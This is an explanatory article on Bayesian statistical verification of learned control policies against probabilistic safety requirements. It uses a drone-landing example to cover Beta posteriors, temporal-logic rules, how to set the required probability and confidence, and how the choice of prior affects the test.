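# Bayesian verification of a learned policy against a probabilistic safety requirement

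## What is being verified, and how episodes become a probability

Bayesian verification of a learned policy is a statistical test of whether a learned controller obeys a safety rule often enough. A policy is the learned rule, possibly random, that picks an action from what the agent observes. Many policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The tester runs the finished policy many times, marks each run as a pass or a failure, and applies Bayes' theorem to get a probability that the policy meets the requirement. The method comes from statistical model checking, which tests how a random system behaves over time by sampling runs instead of exploring all its states.

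A policy that scores well in training still needs to be tested. *VESPA* (2026), which presents a method for checking and repairing decision-tree policies, reports that a policy's average return (its mean total reward per run) did not indicate whether the policy was safe.

### A landing controller

One example of a learned policy is a neural network that lands a small drone on a pad. An episode is one complete run, from a sampled starting state to touchdown or a 60-second limit. The drone passes if it lands on the pad in time, touches down at less than 2 metres per second and never tilts by more than 20 degrees. Engineers use temporal logic to write rules like these, which apply to a whole run rather than a single moment.

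For each episode, the tester draws the height, sideways drift and wind from the operating distribution, which is the distribution of starting states and disturbances that represents the conditions of real use. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) test a cart-pole and a quadrotor this way. Each of their scenarios combines a starting state, drawn uniformly from a bounded region, with a random sequence of disturbances.

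The satisfaction probability, p, is the unknown chance that a random episode obeys the rule. It depends on both the policy and the operating distribution, and it is an average over all episodes in that distribution. Suppose 90% of episodes are calm and 10% are windy, and the drone passes 99% of the calm ones but only 60% of the windy ones. Then p = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. The drone would meet a requirement of 0.95 even though it fails 40% of windy landings.

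The requirement needs two numbers because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Gusts and starting positions vary, so the policy would sometimes fail even if the tester knew p exactly. The required probability, p_req, limits these failures by setting the lowest acceptable p. The tester is also uncertain about p, having seen only some of the episodes that could occur. The required confidence, c_req, limits that uncertainty. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, use the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty for the variation in the environment, which no amount of data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty for the ignorance of p, which shrinks with every episode. Ten million test landings would determine p to about three decimal places but would not change how often the drone crashes.

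For the drone, let p_req be 0.95 and c_req 0.99. A failure rate of up to one in twenty would probably be too high for a real landing controller, but 0.95 keeps the arithmetic short.

### Each episode is a biased coin toss

An episode either passes or fails, so it can be modeled as a Bernoulli trial, like one toss of a possibly biased coin. For this model to hold, every episode must have the same chance p of passing, so the policy and the operating distribution must stay fixed. Episodes must also be independent given p, so the tester draws a new starting state and new wind for each one. Belzner and Wirsing warn that pass counts collected during training violate the first condition, because the policy changes as it learns. This problem does not arise if the counts are collected after training, on the fixed policy.

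The coin model holds even though the windy landings above are much harder than the calm ones. The tester does not choose which kind comes next, so each draw from the mixture has the same 0.951 probability of passing.

If the policy picks its actions at random, that randomness also affects the probability being verified, so the tester has to run the policy exactly as it will run in use. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) computed a probability of 1.0 that a policy playing a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber would eventually collide. When they replaced each random choice with the policy's most likely action, the probability fell to 0.0.

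### From counts to posterior confidence

Before the first episode, the tester gives p a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. The simplest is the uniform prior, which has density 1 between 0 and 1 and so treats all values of p alike.

Now suppose that s episodes pass and v fail. For a given p, the probability of that particular sequence is

p^s × (1 − p)^v

whatever the order of passes and failures. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior density, here 1, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The rescaling constant is (s + v + 1)! / (s! v!), and the posterior density is

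(s + v + 1)! / (s! v!) × p^s × (1 − p)^v

This is a Beta distribution, Beta(s+1, v+1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each pass adds one to the first parameter while each failure adds one to the second. Any other Beta prior updates in the same way, which is why the literature favours Beta priors.

The posterior confidence is the share of this distribution that lies at or above p_req:

posterior confidence = 1 − F(p_req)

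where F is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(s+1, v+1), the probability that p lies below a given value. Standard statistical software computes it. The tester approves the policy once the posterior confidence reaches c_req.

When no episode has failed, the posterior confidence can be calculated by hand. After n clean episodes, the posterior density is (n + 1) × p^n, so the mass below p_req is p_req^(n+1) and the posterior confidence is 1 − p_req^(n+1). Ten clean landings give 1 − 0.95^11, or about 0.43, which is up from the 0.05 that the uniform prior assigned before any test but still below 0.5. Two hundred clean landings give 1 − 0.95^201, which is above 0.9999.

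A drone with a p of only 0.90, which is not good enough, would still have about a 35% chance of landing safely ten times in a row, so ten clean landings do little to rule it out. Its chance of landing safely two hundred times in a row is less than one in a billion.

The table adds some cases with failures, computed from the same formula.

| Passes | Failures | Observed pass rate | Posterior confidence that p ≥ 0.95 |
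|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | above 0.9999 |
| 195 | 5 | 97.5% | 0.94 |
| 190 | 10 | 95% | 0.42 |

Ten clean landings out of ten lead to almost the same posterior confidence as 190 passes out of 200, because ten landings tell the tester very little about p, while two hundred show fairly well that p is close to the threshold. Even 195 passes out of 200, well above 95%, would give a confidence below a c_req of 0.99.

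*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) uses a simulated coin with a true success probability of 0.84 to illustrate how the posterior narrows as tosses accumulate. They started from a uniform prior and kept tossing until an interval of half-width 0.01 held at least 99.9% of the posterior. In the run shown, the posterior still spread over roughly 0.825 to 0.9 after 1,000 tosses, and it took 14,775 tosses to reach the stopping point.

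### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Credible intervals are easily confused with confidence intervals. A credible interval is a range that contains p with a stated posterior probability. After ten clean landings, the range from 0.762 to 1 is a 95% credible interval, because 0.762^11 is about 0.05. A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true p in at least a stated share of repetitions, whatever p is. The usual exact procedure sets the lower end at the value of p for which ten clean landings would have a 5% chance. Since 0.741^10 is about 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.741 to 1. After two hundred clean landings, both lower ends are about 0.985.

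A Bayesian credible interval and a confidence interval can be nearly the same numerically but make different claims. With a confidence interval, the parameter is fixed and the interval is random, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. A 95% procedure produces intervals that contain the parameter for 95% of data sets over many repetitions, but it can still occasionally produce an interval that almost certainly misses. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) lists the "fundamental confidence fallacy", which is taking the procedure's success rate for the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Usage in the field adds to the confusion, since Zuliani and colleagues call their own Bayesian estimate a confidence interval although they compute a posterior probability.

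Someone deciding whether to fly this drone wants to know how probable it is that this policy meets the requirement, and only the posterior gives that probability. Computing it requires a prior, and the result carries no automatic guarantee about repetitions. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* also notes that credible intervals do not in general capture the true value at their stated rate. The same caution applies to c_req, which Belzner and Wirsing describe as a cap on the rate of false verdicts. For approvals, that description is correct across a population of policies whose true p values follow the prior, but it may not be correct for a policy with one particular p.

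In practice, credible intervals often do well on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 items to compare ways of computing error bars for language model scores. At small sizes, only Bayesian credible intervals and the Wilson confidence interval came close to their stated coverage. The familiar interval based on the central limit theorem did not, and it would be a particularly bad choice for the drone because after ten clean landings it has zero width and contains only p = 1.

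### Why testers sample instead of proving

When an exhaustive model checker can finish, it improves on these methods by working through every state the system can reach and computing p to high numerical precision, without sampling error. But Zuliani and colleagues put the practical limit of such numerical methods at about 10^7 to 10^8 states. If six quantities describe the drone's motion and a modeller divides each into 100 steps, the model has 10^12 states before it includes wind.

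Verification is harder when the policy is a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts with the easiest question about such a policy, which is whether any observation within a given range leads to a forbidden action at a single step. Even this problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of exact solvers grows exponentially with the size of the network. Questions about whole episodes are harder because the checker has to combine a model of the environment with an automaton that tracks the temporal rule, and the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system.

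Some methods avoid parts of this problem. Gross and Spieker query the network at each state it can reach and pass the resulting model to an exact checker, so the number of layers and neurons does not limit the method, but the number of states does. For a grid game with one agent and two moving obstacles, the model had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the analysis took about 22 minutes. The method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory, so it does not apply to a drone in continuous flight. Decision trees are easier to analyse than neural networks, and *VESPA* reports fully proven tree policies in 53 of 60 runs on one benchmark. On another, memory ran out before the proof covered the full length of an episode. Exhaustive checking is therefore worth trying on small problems and simple policies, since a successful proof is stronger evidence than any number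 of episodes without a violation.

Sampling needs only a way to run the policy and score the run. The posterior formula contains two counts and a threshold, but not the size of the network or the number of states. The drawback, as Marzari and colleagues describe it, is that the tester gets a statement with a confidence attached instead of a guarantee of absolute safety.

### Where the method came from

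Statistical model checking began with this trade. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, proposed a procedure that needs only sample runs of a system. They called it "probabilistic in two senses" because both the property and the verdict involve probability. The user sets one limit on the chance of rejecting a true property and another on the chance of accepting a false one. Younes and Musliner (2002), in *Probabilistic plan verification through acceptance sampling*, applied the idea to automatically generated plans, which are similar to policies. Both papers used statistical methods from industrial quality control, and neither was Bayesian, since they treated p as a fixed unknown with no distribution over it.

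Jha, Clarke and colleagues introduced the Bayesian test in 2009, in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*. They kept simulating until the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the requirement is met than if it is not, passed a threshold in either direction. They reported that this took fewer simulations than the classical sequential test. Zuliani (2014), in *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications*, credits them with introducing the Bayesian approach to the field. They claimed only to be the first to use Bayesian sequential hypothesis testing there, which is more accurate, because an earlier Bayesian method that they cite estimated p without testing a hypothesis. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke added Bayesian interval estimation, the procedure behind the coin example, in a 2010 conference paper and a fuller 2013 article,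 and tried it on a model of a fault-tolerant fuel controller.

Later work applied statistical verification to learned policies in two ways. In deep statistical model checking, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes, a neural network chooses the actions while a non-Bayesian statistical checker samples runs of a formal model of the task. Belzner and Wirsing took a Bayesian approach in work they circulated in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They included both p_req and c_req in the requirement and computed confidence from the Beta(s+1, v+1) posterior. They used this confidence during training to set how much weight the learner gave to safety relative to reward, and after training to decide whether the frozen policy passed.

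## Stating the requirement: the safety rule, the required probability and the required confidence

The drone's safety rule has so far been stated only in English. To score thousands of landings automatically, the tester needs a formula that a program can evaluate, and small choices in that formula change which events count towards p. The tester also has to set p_req, which limits how often the policy may fail, and c_req, which is how confident the tester must be that the policy meets that limit before approving it.

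### Writing the rule as a formula

Each episode produces a trace, a record of the measured quantities at each time step. If the drone logs its height, position, speed and tilt 50 times a second, a 60-second landing gives 3,000 steps. A program can check comparisons such as tilt ≤ 20° at each step. Temporal logic combines these comparisons into conditions on the whole trace.

Zuliani and colleagues use bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL), in which each temporal operator has a time limit t.

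| Operator | Notation | When a trace satisfies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G^t φ | φ holds at every step up to time t | Tilt stays within 20° for 60 seconds |
| Eventually | F^t φ | φ holds at some step up to time t | The drone touches the pad within 60 seconds |
| Until | φ U^t ψ | ψ holds at some step up to time t, and φ holds at every step before it | Tilt stays within 20° until the drone touches the pad, within 60 seconds |

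The first two operators follow from the third. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". The drone's rule needs only one "until":

(airborne and tilt ≤ 20°) U^60 (on the pad and speed < 2 m/s and tilt ≤ 20°)

In words, the rule requires the drone to stay airborne and within 20 degrees of level until, at some moment in the first 60 seconds, it is on the pad, moving at less than 2 metres per second and still within 20 degrees of level. Without the "airborne" condition, a drone that hit the ground beside the pad, bounced and then settled gently on the pad could pass. The tilt limit appears on both sides of "until" because the left-hand condition need not hold at the step when the right-hand condition becomes true.

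Operators can also sit inside one another. For their fuel controller, Zuliani and colleagues test the formula

not F^100 G^1 (fuel flow = 0)

The rule is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner part describes the condition "fuel flow = 0" holding for a full second that begins at some point in the first 100 seconds, and the "not" at the front forbids this. A half-second interruption is therefore allowed.

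A probability bound in front of the formula φ turns a rule for one episode into a requirement on the policy. P≥0.95(φ) means that a random episode satisfies φ with probability at least 0.95. One bad landing violates φ, but the policy can still meet the requirement, so the tester has to count how many episodes satisfy φ instead of searching for a single counterexample.

Belzner and Wirsing write their rules in a bounded form of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Each formula applies one temporal operator to a plain condition on the state, and the length of the episode sets the time limit. They add their own operator for the required confidence, so a full requirement has the form P≥p_req(always φ) and C≥c_req. The fuel rule does not fit this form directly because it has an "always" inside an "eventually". One probability bound at the front of the formula is enough to approve a single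 policy, but ordinary PCTL also allows one bound inside another, as in "with probability 0.9, reach a state from which a safe landing has probability 0.99". Such formulas are harder to test by sampling because the result of the inner test may be wrong. Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, account for the error rates of the inner tests in the outer one.

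Adding variables to the trace can let a simple logic express more requirements. In one of Belzner and Wirsing's tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle and should stay at least 0.1 units away from it, but is allowed a small number of collisions (one or four, depending on the experiment). They add to the state a collision counter that the policy does not see. A plain "always" can then express the limit by requiring that, at every step, the agent either keeps its distance or has had no more than the allowed number of collisions.

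In another of their tasks, the agent has to reach a target square while avoiding a moving obstacle, but the rule printed in the draft of their article compares the agent's position with the target instead of the obstacle, presumably by mistake. Read literally, the rule would let an agent collide any number of times and still pass, as long as it never reached the target. Such mistakes are easy to make, but a tester can catch them by running the checker on a few traces whose correct verdict is obvious.

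### The zero-cost test

Reinforcement learning software usually records a cost at each step, so it helps to express the rule as a cost. For "always φ", Belzner and Wirsing assign zero cost to a state that satisfies φ and a positive cost to one that violates it. They add up the costs over the episode, including the starting state's, and prove that the total is zero exactly when φ holds throughout. If the drone's tilt at four successive steps is 5, 12, 23 and 8 degrees, the costs are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the total is 1 and the episode fails.

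The same test works for the other operators, with a suitable cost defined for each. For "eventually φ", the cost is 1 if φ never holds and 0 if it holds at least once.

The equivalence holds only if costs are never negative. If the software recorded "tilt minus 20" as the cost, a long stretch of level flight would build up a negative total and cancel out the cost of a dangerous lurch. Curcio and colleagues avoid this by replacing every negative value with zero before adding. They also keep a separate total for each constraint and require every total to be zero.

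Some evaluations allow a positive total cost. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptance tests for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, and it counts a safety violation only when the summed cost exceeds a budget d. This is the zero-cost test when d = 0. A larger d weakens the rule, so the same policy can satisfy it with much higher probability.

GS and colleagues also point out that a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending its episodes immediately, so they count an episode as a failure if it violates the safety limit or misses its goal. The drone's "until" formula has the same effect, since hovering safely for 60 seconds does not satisfy it.

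### Why the rule needs a time limit

The time limits in a formula determine how long the tester has to watch. Zuliani and colleagues show how to calculate this duration. A plain comparison needs no time, "and" and "or" need the longer of their two parts, and a temporal operator adds its own limit to whatever its parts need. The drone's rule therefore needs 60 seconds, and the fuel rule needs 100 + 1 = 101. Zuliani and colleagues prove that two traces which agree up to this point get the same verdict, so the simulation can stop there. It can stop earlier if the verdict is certain, for example when the drone hits the ground.

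If a rule has no time limit, a finite episode may not settle whether it holds. A single violation refutes "the tilt never exceeds 20 degrees", but no finite flight can confirm it. A landing confirms "the drone eventually lands", but no amount of hovering can refute it. No finite flight can confirm or refute "the drone returns to its base again and again, forever".

A safety rule with no time limit also makes a poor requirement because, as Belzner and Wirsing observe, every possible event occurs almost surely in the limit. Suppose a flight policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in each hour of flight. Its chance of flying 10,000 hours without a crash is about 37%, its chance of flying 100,000 hours is about 0.005%, and its chance of flying forever is zero. This policy would fail a requirement to be safe forever with probability 0.95, and so would a policy a thousand times safer.

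The usual solution is to choose a finite horizon. Curcio and colleagues assess safety over a finite number of steps, and Das and Prabhakar allow only finite time limits in their formulas. For systems that run continuously, Belzner and Wirsing suggest stating a failure rate instead, as aviation does in its targets. They also suggest average-reward methods and Büchi automata, which accept or reject infinite runs, but they leave all three to future work. Zuliani and colleagues cite a method by Grosu and Smolka that samples walks ending in a cycle, so a finite record describes an infinite run. This works when a system can return to exactly the same state, which a drone in continuous flight practically never does.

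A time limit in simulated seconds does not guarantee that the simulation will finish, because the simulator can take ever smaller steps and never reach the limit. Zuliani and colleagues warn that discarding such runs may bias the result. For example, if the drone simulator tends to hang during violent manoeuvres, discarding the hung episodes removes failures from the sample.

### Several constraints at once

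A safe landing usually means meeting several limits together. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) count a landing as safe only if the position error, vertical speed, pitch angle and horizontal speed are all within tolerance and each of the two landing legs makes firm contact. Here p is the probability that all six conditions hold in the same episode.

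The tester should evaluate all six conditions on each episode and record a single pass or failure. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent, as Jiang and Yang note, but the physics of landing links them. Suppose each condition holds in 95% of episodes. Multiplication gives 0.95^6, or about 0.74, but the true probability of meeting all six is 0.95 if the failures all occur in the same gusty episodes, and 0.70 if no two failures coincide. The separate rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the joint probability. They are still useful for finding out which limits the policy tends to break.

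Rules about several agents raise the same issue. Das and Prabhakar consider two robots that move on a grid and must not collide. One robot's path alone is not enough to determine whether they collide, so Das and Prabhakar use a logic that refers to both paths at once.

When failures differ in severity, one combined rule may be too crude. Touching down hard enough to crack a landing leg and landing on a bystander are both failures, but nobody would tolerate them equally often. The tester can write a rule for each, give each its own p_req and score both on the same episodes. If the posterior confidence is 0.99 for each requirement, the probability that the policy meets both is at least 0.98, because the probability that it misses at least one is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

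### Setting the required probability

The value of p_req should come from the harm that people are prepared to tolerate and from how often the policy will run. If a fleet runs E episodes a year, a failed episode causes h injuries on average, and H injuries a year is the most that the operator will accept, then

p_req = 1 − H / (E × h)

A fleet of 50 drones that each make 400 landings a year makes 20,000 landings a year. If one failed landing in 100 injures someone and the operator accepts one injury in ten years, the fleet may have 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 failed landings a year, so p_req = 1 − 10/20,000 = 0.9995. At the 0.95 used in the example so far, the fleet could have 1,000 failed landings and ten injuries a year. Two hundred clean test landings, more than enough for a p_req of 0.95, give a posterior confidence of only about 0.10 that p ≥ 0.9995.

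Safety figures can use different units, such as per time step or per landing, and confusing them can be a serious mistake. If every step carries the same risk, a policy that is 99.9% safe at each time step has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of getting through a 3,000-step landing safely. The table converts p_req into other units.

| p_req per episode | Failure chance per step (3,000 equal steps) | Chance that 100 episodes are all safe | Expected failures in 10,000 episodes |
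|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 3.4 in 1,000,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 3.3 in 10,000,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 3.3 in 100,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The first column of results gives only an average over the landing. Most of the danger to a drone comes in the last few seconds, so an episode-level result does not show how safe any particular step is.

The column for 100 episodes assumes that failures are independent. In real use they may cluster, for example when a whole fleet lands in the same storm. Clustering makes both zero failures and many failures more likely. The expected number of failures does not depend on independence, so it is the safer figure for deriving p_req.

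### Failure targets in official standards

Safety standards use this kind of reasoning and often give target figures. The best-known is one in a billion, or 10^-9, per hour for each aircraft failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall objective for an aircraft's systems is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, each may contribute one hundredth of that total.

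For airliners in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the allowed probability of an outcome according to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
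| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

The tester has to convert such a per-hour limit into a per-episode limit. If a flight lasts half an hour and includes one landing, a limit of 10^-5 per hour becomes 5 × 10^-6 per flight. If that whole limit were allocated to the landing policy, its p_req would be 0.999995.

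The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, so meeting them is evidence in a design's favour but may not be enough. For catastrophic outcomes, the FAA considers a purely numerical analysis generally insufficient. It also requires that no single failure can cause the catastrophe, which counting episodes cannot establish.

IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related computer systems in industry, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). In the 1998 edition, SIL n means an average probability of failure per demand between 10^-(n+1) and 10^-n for a function that acts only on occasional demand (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007, *Confidence*). SIL 1 covers failure rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and SIL 2 covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If one landing counts as one demand, a p_req of 0.95 falls in the SIL 1 band and the 0.9995 derived from injuries falls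 in the SIL 3 band.

Official figures for confidence are much less clear. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the 1998 standard does not state how confident an assessor must be that a system belongs to its level. It requires at least 70% confidence for operating history and for data on hardware failure rates, and its worked examples use 95% and 99%. The part on software does not mention confidence. The standard is also inconsistent about whether statistics apply to software. One part rejects numerical reliability figures for software, while others discuss statistical testing.

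### Setting the required confidence

The tester can derive c_req from the cost of the two possible mistakes. A false approval puts a policy with p below p_req into use, at a loss L_FA. A false rejection withholds a policy that meets the requirement, at a loss L_FR. Let C be the posterior confidence at the moment of decision. Approving is wrong with probability 1 − C and rejecting is wrong with probability C, so the expected losses are

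approve: (1 − C) × L_FA

reject: C × L_FR

Approval has the smaller expected loss when

C > L_FA / (L_FA + L_FR)

and the right-hand side is c_req. If a false approval of the drone policy would cost $990,000 in accidents and recalls, and a false rejection would cost $10,000 in retraining and delay, then c_req is 990,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.99.

A required confidence c_req implies that a false approval is c_req / (1 − c_req) times as bad as a false rejection. This ratio is 19 for a c_req of 0.95, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. The 70% in IEC 61508, if it were a posterior confidence, would imply a ratio of only about 2.3. Someone who finds 0.95 a natural choice may still think that approving a dangerous controller is far more than 19 times as bad as retraining a good one.

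The formula simplifies the decision by assigning the same loss to every false approval, although a policy with p = 0.949 barely misses the drone's requirement and one with p = 0.5 crashes about half the time. If the size of the shortfall matters, the tester can define a loss for each decision at each value of p, average it over the posterior and compare the averages.

The second simplification is that the tester must decide now. In most tests, the tester can also run another episode, usually with little effort, so there is a range of confidence in which continuing is better than approving or rejecting. The rejection threshold then needs its own justification. Belzner and Wirsing reject when the posterior confidence falls to 1 − c_req, and Jiang and Yang reject at 0.05. These symmetric thresholds protect equally against false approval and false rejection, which is hard to reconcile with the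 view that one is much worse than the other. Jiang and Yang hold that view, focusing on false approval because it may have more severe consequences and leaving the consequences of false rejection to future work.

### Why the two numbers cannot replace each other

The same test results support many pairs of probability and confidence. Two hundred clean landings give a posterior confidence above 0.9999 that p ≥ 0.95, about 0.87 that p ≥ 0.99 and about 0.18 that p ≥ 0.999. A tester might therefore seem able to accept a lower p_req in exchange for a higher c_req.

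The required probability sets how much risk is tolerated, and the required confidence limits statistical uncertainty (GS and colleagues). More testing can raise the confidence, but it cannot make the policy safer.

The difference also affects how failures are spread across landings. Suppose one policy is known to fail in 1% of landings, and another has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of always failing. Under either policy, the next landing has a 1% chance of failing, and a fleet should expect one failure in 100 landings. With the first policy, the chance of at least one failure in those 100 landings is 63%, and there will rarely be more than a few. With the second, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 100 landings fail. A low p_req therefore permits scattered accidents, while a low c_req permits a small chance that the whole fleet is running a bad policy.

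British safety practice has a similar pair of ideas. Regulators require failure rates to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Bloomfield and colleagues report that a study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of them, also recommended that assessors be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that the claimed rate is true. Regulators had not adopted this second principle by the time of their 2007 paper. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that confidence matters because assessors can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty.

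### The chance that the next episode fails

Someone standing under the drone cares about both kinds of uncertainty at once, and one number combines them. It is the predictive probability of failure, the chance that the next episode fails given everything observed so far. With the uniform prior, s passes and v failures, it is

(v + 1) / (s + v + 2)

The predictive probability that the next landing fails is 1/12, or about 8%, after ten clean landings and 1/202, or about 0.5%, after two hundred. After 195 passes and 5 failures it is 6/202, or about 3%. This is below the 5% that the drone's requirement allows, but the tester does not approve the policy because the posterior confidence that it meets the requirement is only 0.94, which is less than c_req. The predictive probability averages over all values of p, including those that violate the requirement, whereas c_req limits how much posterior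 probability those values can have.

Sometimes an assessor has only the claim itself, "p is at least p_req, with confidence c", and not the full posterior. Bloomfield and colleagues work out the worst case. The most pessimistic distribution that fits the claim places all of the confidence c exactly at p_req and all of the remaining doubt at p = 0, where every episode fails. The next episode then passes with probability c × p_req, so its chance of failure is at most

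1 − c × p_req

For the drone, this bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Neither number can compensate for the other. Claiming a perfect policy (p_req = 1) while c stays at 0.99 would lower the bound only to 1%, and being certain of the claim (c = 1) while p_req stays at 0.95 would lower it only to 5%.

A strict target requires very high confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an assessor who claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the next demand. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%, which they doubt any expert would express or anyone else would believe.

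The bound is deliberately harsh, and test data usually justify a better figure. A run of 89 clean landings is just enough to reach a posterior confidence of 0.99 that p ≥ 0.95. The predictive probability of failure is then 1/91, or about 1.1%, because the record rules out a policy that always crashes. The worst-case formula matters more when the confidence rests on expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety specialists to assess a protection system. Three doubted it strongly. The others were about 90% confident that it belonged in SIL 2 or better, but their average failure probability was 0.01, at the boundary with SIL 1, because the small probability they gave to much higher failure rates raised the average.

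### The values that published studies use

The table lists the thresholds in five publications. The loss ratio and the worst-case chance of failure come from the formulas above. Both require a posterior confidence, so they do not apply to the two studies that use classical confidence levels.

| Study and system | p_req | Confidence | Implied loss ratio | Worst-case chance that the next episode fails | Reason given for the values |
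|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuliani and colleagues, fuel controller (not learned) | 0.9 and 0.99 | About 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.1% and 1.1% | Confidence chosen to keep error rates below 0.001; no reason for that limit |
| Belzner and Wirsing, following a particle | 0.85 | 0.98 | 49 | 16.7% | None |
| Belzner and Wirsing, avoiding an obstacle | 0.9 | 0.98 | 49 | 11.8% | None |
| Jiang and Yang, landing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 | 9.8% | "Representative" of high reliability |
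| Curcio and colleagues, cart-pole and quadrotor | 0.99 | 99% (classical) | – | – | None |
| GS and colleagues, example values | 0.95 | 90% (classical) | – | – | Purpose of each number explained, values not derived |

Zuliani and colleagues set a Bayes factor threshold of 1,000. Because they give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, this threshold corresponds to a posterior confidence of about 0.999.

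None of these studies derives p_req from tolerable harm or the required confidence from losses. Their values are therefore poor precedents for a real approval, although the omission is understandable in papers meant to show that a method works, and moderate thresholds keep the experiments short. Belzner and Wirsing's 0.85 allows more failures than the weakest SIL band, and their 0.9 is at the edge of that band. Curcio and colleagues use the strictest p_req for a learned policy, 0.99, which permits one failure in 100 episodes, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. An operator with the injury figures in the fleet example would need a failure limit 20 times as strict.

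## Choosing the prior

Every posterior confidence so far started from the uniform prior. When a test produces no failures, a different prior can cut the number of episodes needed for approval from hundreds to fewer than twenty. Suppose the drone must meet a stricter requirement, with p_req = 0.99 and c_req = 0.95, and every test landing succeeds.

### How much the prior decides

With the uniform prior, the posterior confidence after n clean episodes is 1 − 0.99^(n+1), which first reaches 0.95 at n = 298. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle, the confidence reaches 0.95 after only about 190 clean episodes.

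A third prior gives a 50% probability to the policy never failing (p = 1) and spreads the other 50% uniformly between 0 and 1. It needs only 16. A policy that never fails is certain to produce n clean episodes. Under the uniform half of the prior, the average probability of n clean episodes is 1/(n + 1), of which values of p below p_req contribute p_req^(n+1)/(n + 1). Bayes' theorem divides the part that violates the requirement by the total:

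posterior doubt = [½ × p_req^(n+1)/(n + 1)] / [½ + ½ × 1/(n + 1)] = p_req^(n+1)/(n + 2)

After 15 clean episodes the doubt is 0.0501, just too high, and after 16 it is 0.047.

The table compares these priors and one more, which assigns equal probability to each tenfold range of the failure rate. The last column shows how often a policy with p = 0.98, which fails twice as often as the requirement allows, would pass the test.

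| Prior | Prior probability that p ≥ 0.99 | Clean episodes needed | Chance that a policy with p = 0.98 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 298 | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys | 6% | About 190 | 2% |
| Even over powers of ten, from 1 failure in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1 | 67% | 59 | 30% |
| Half on "never fails", half uniform | 50.5% | 16 | 72% |

The uniform prior gives a 1% probability to the policy meeting the requirement, because the values from 0.99 to 1 make up 1% of the range. The prior odds are therefore 99 to 1 against, and approval requires odds of 19 to 1 in favour, so the clean episodes must provide a Bayes factor of 99 × 19 = 1,881.

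A prior can also be uniform on one scale and not on another. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists this among the standard objections to the uniform prior. A tester who thinks in orders of magnitude might find a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The prior in the third row expresses this belief and needs about a fifth as many episodes as the uniform prior. The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived his prior from a rule that gives equivalent results whichever scale is used.

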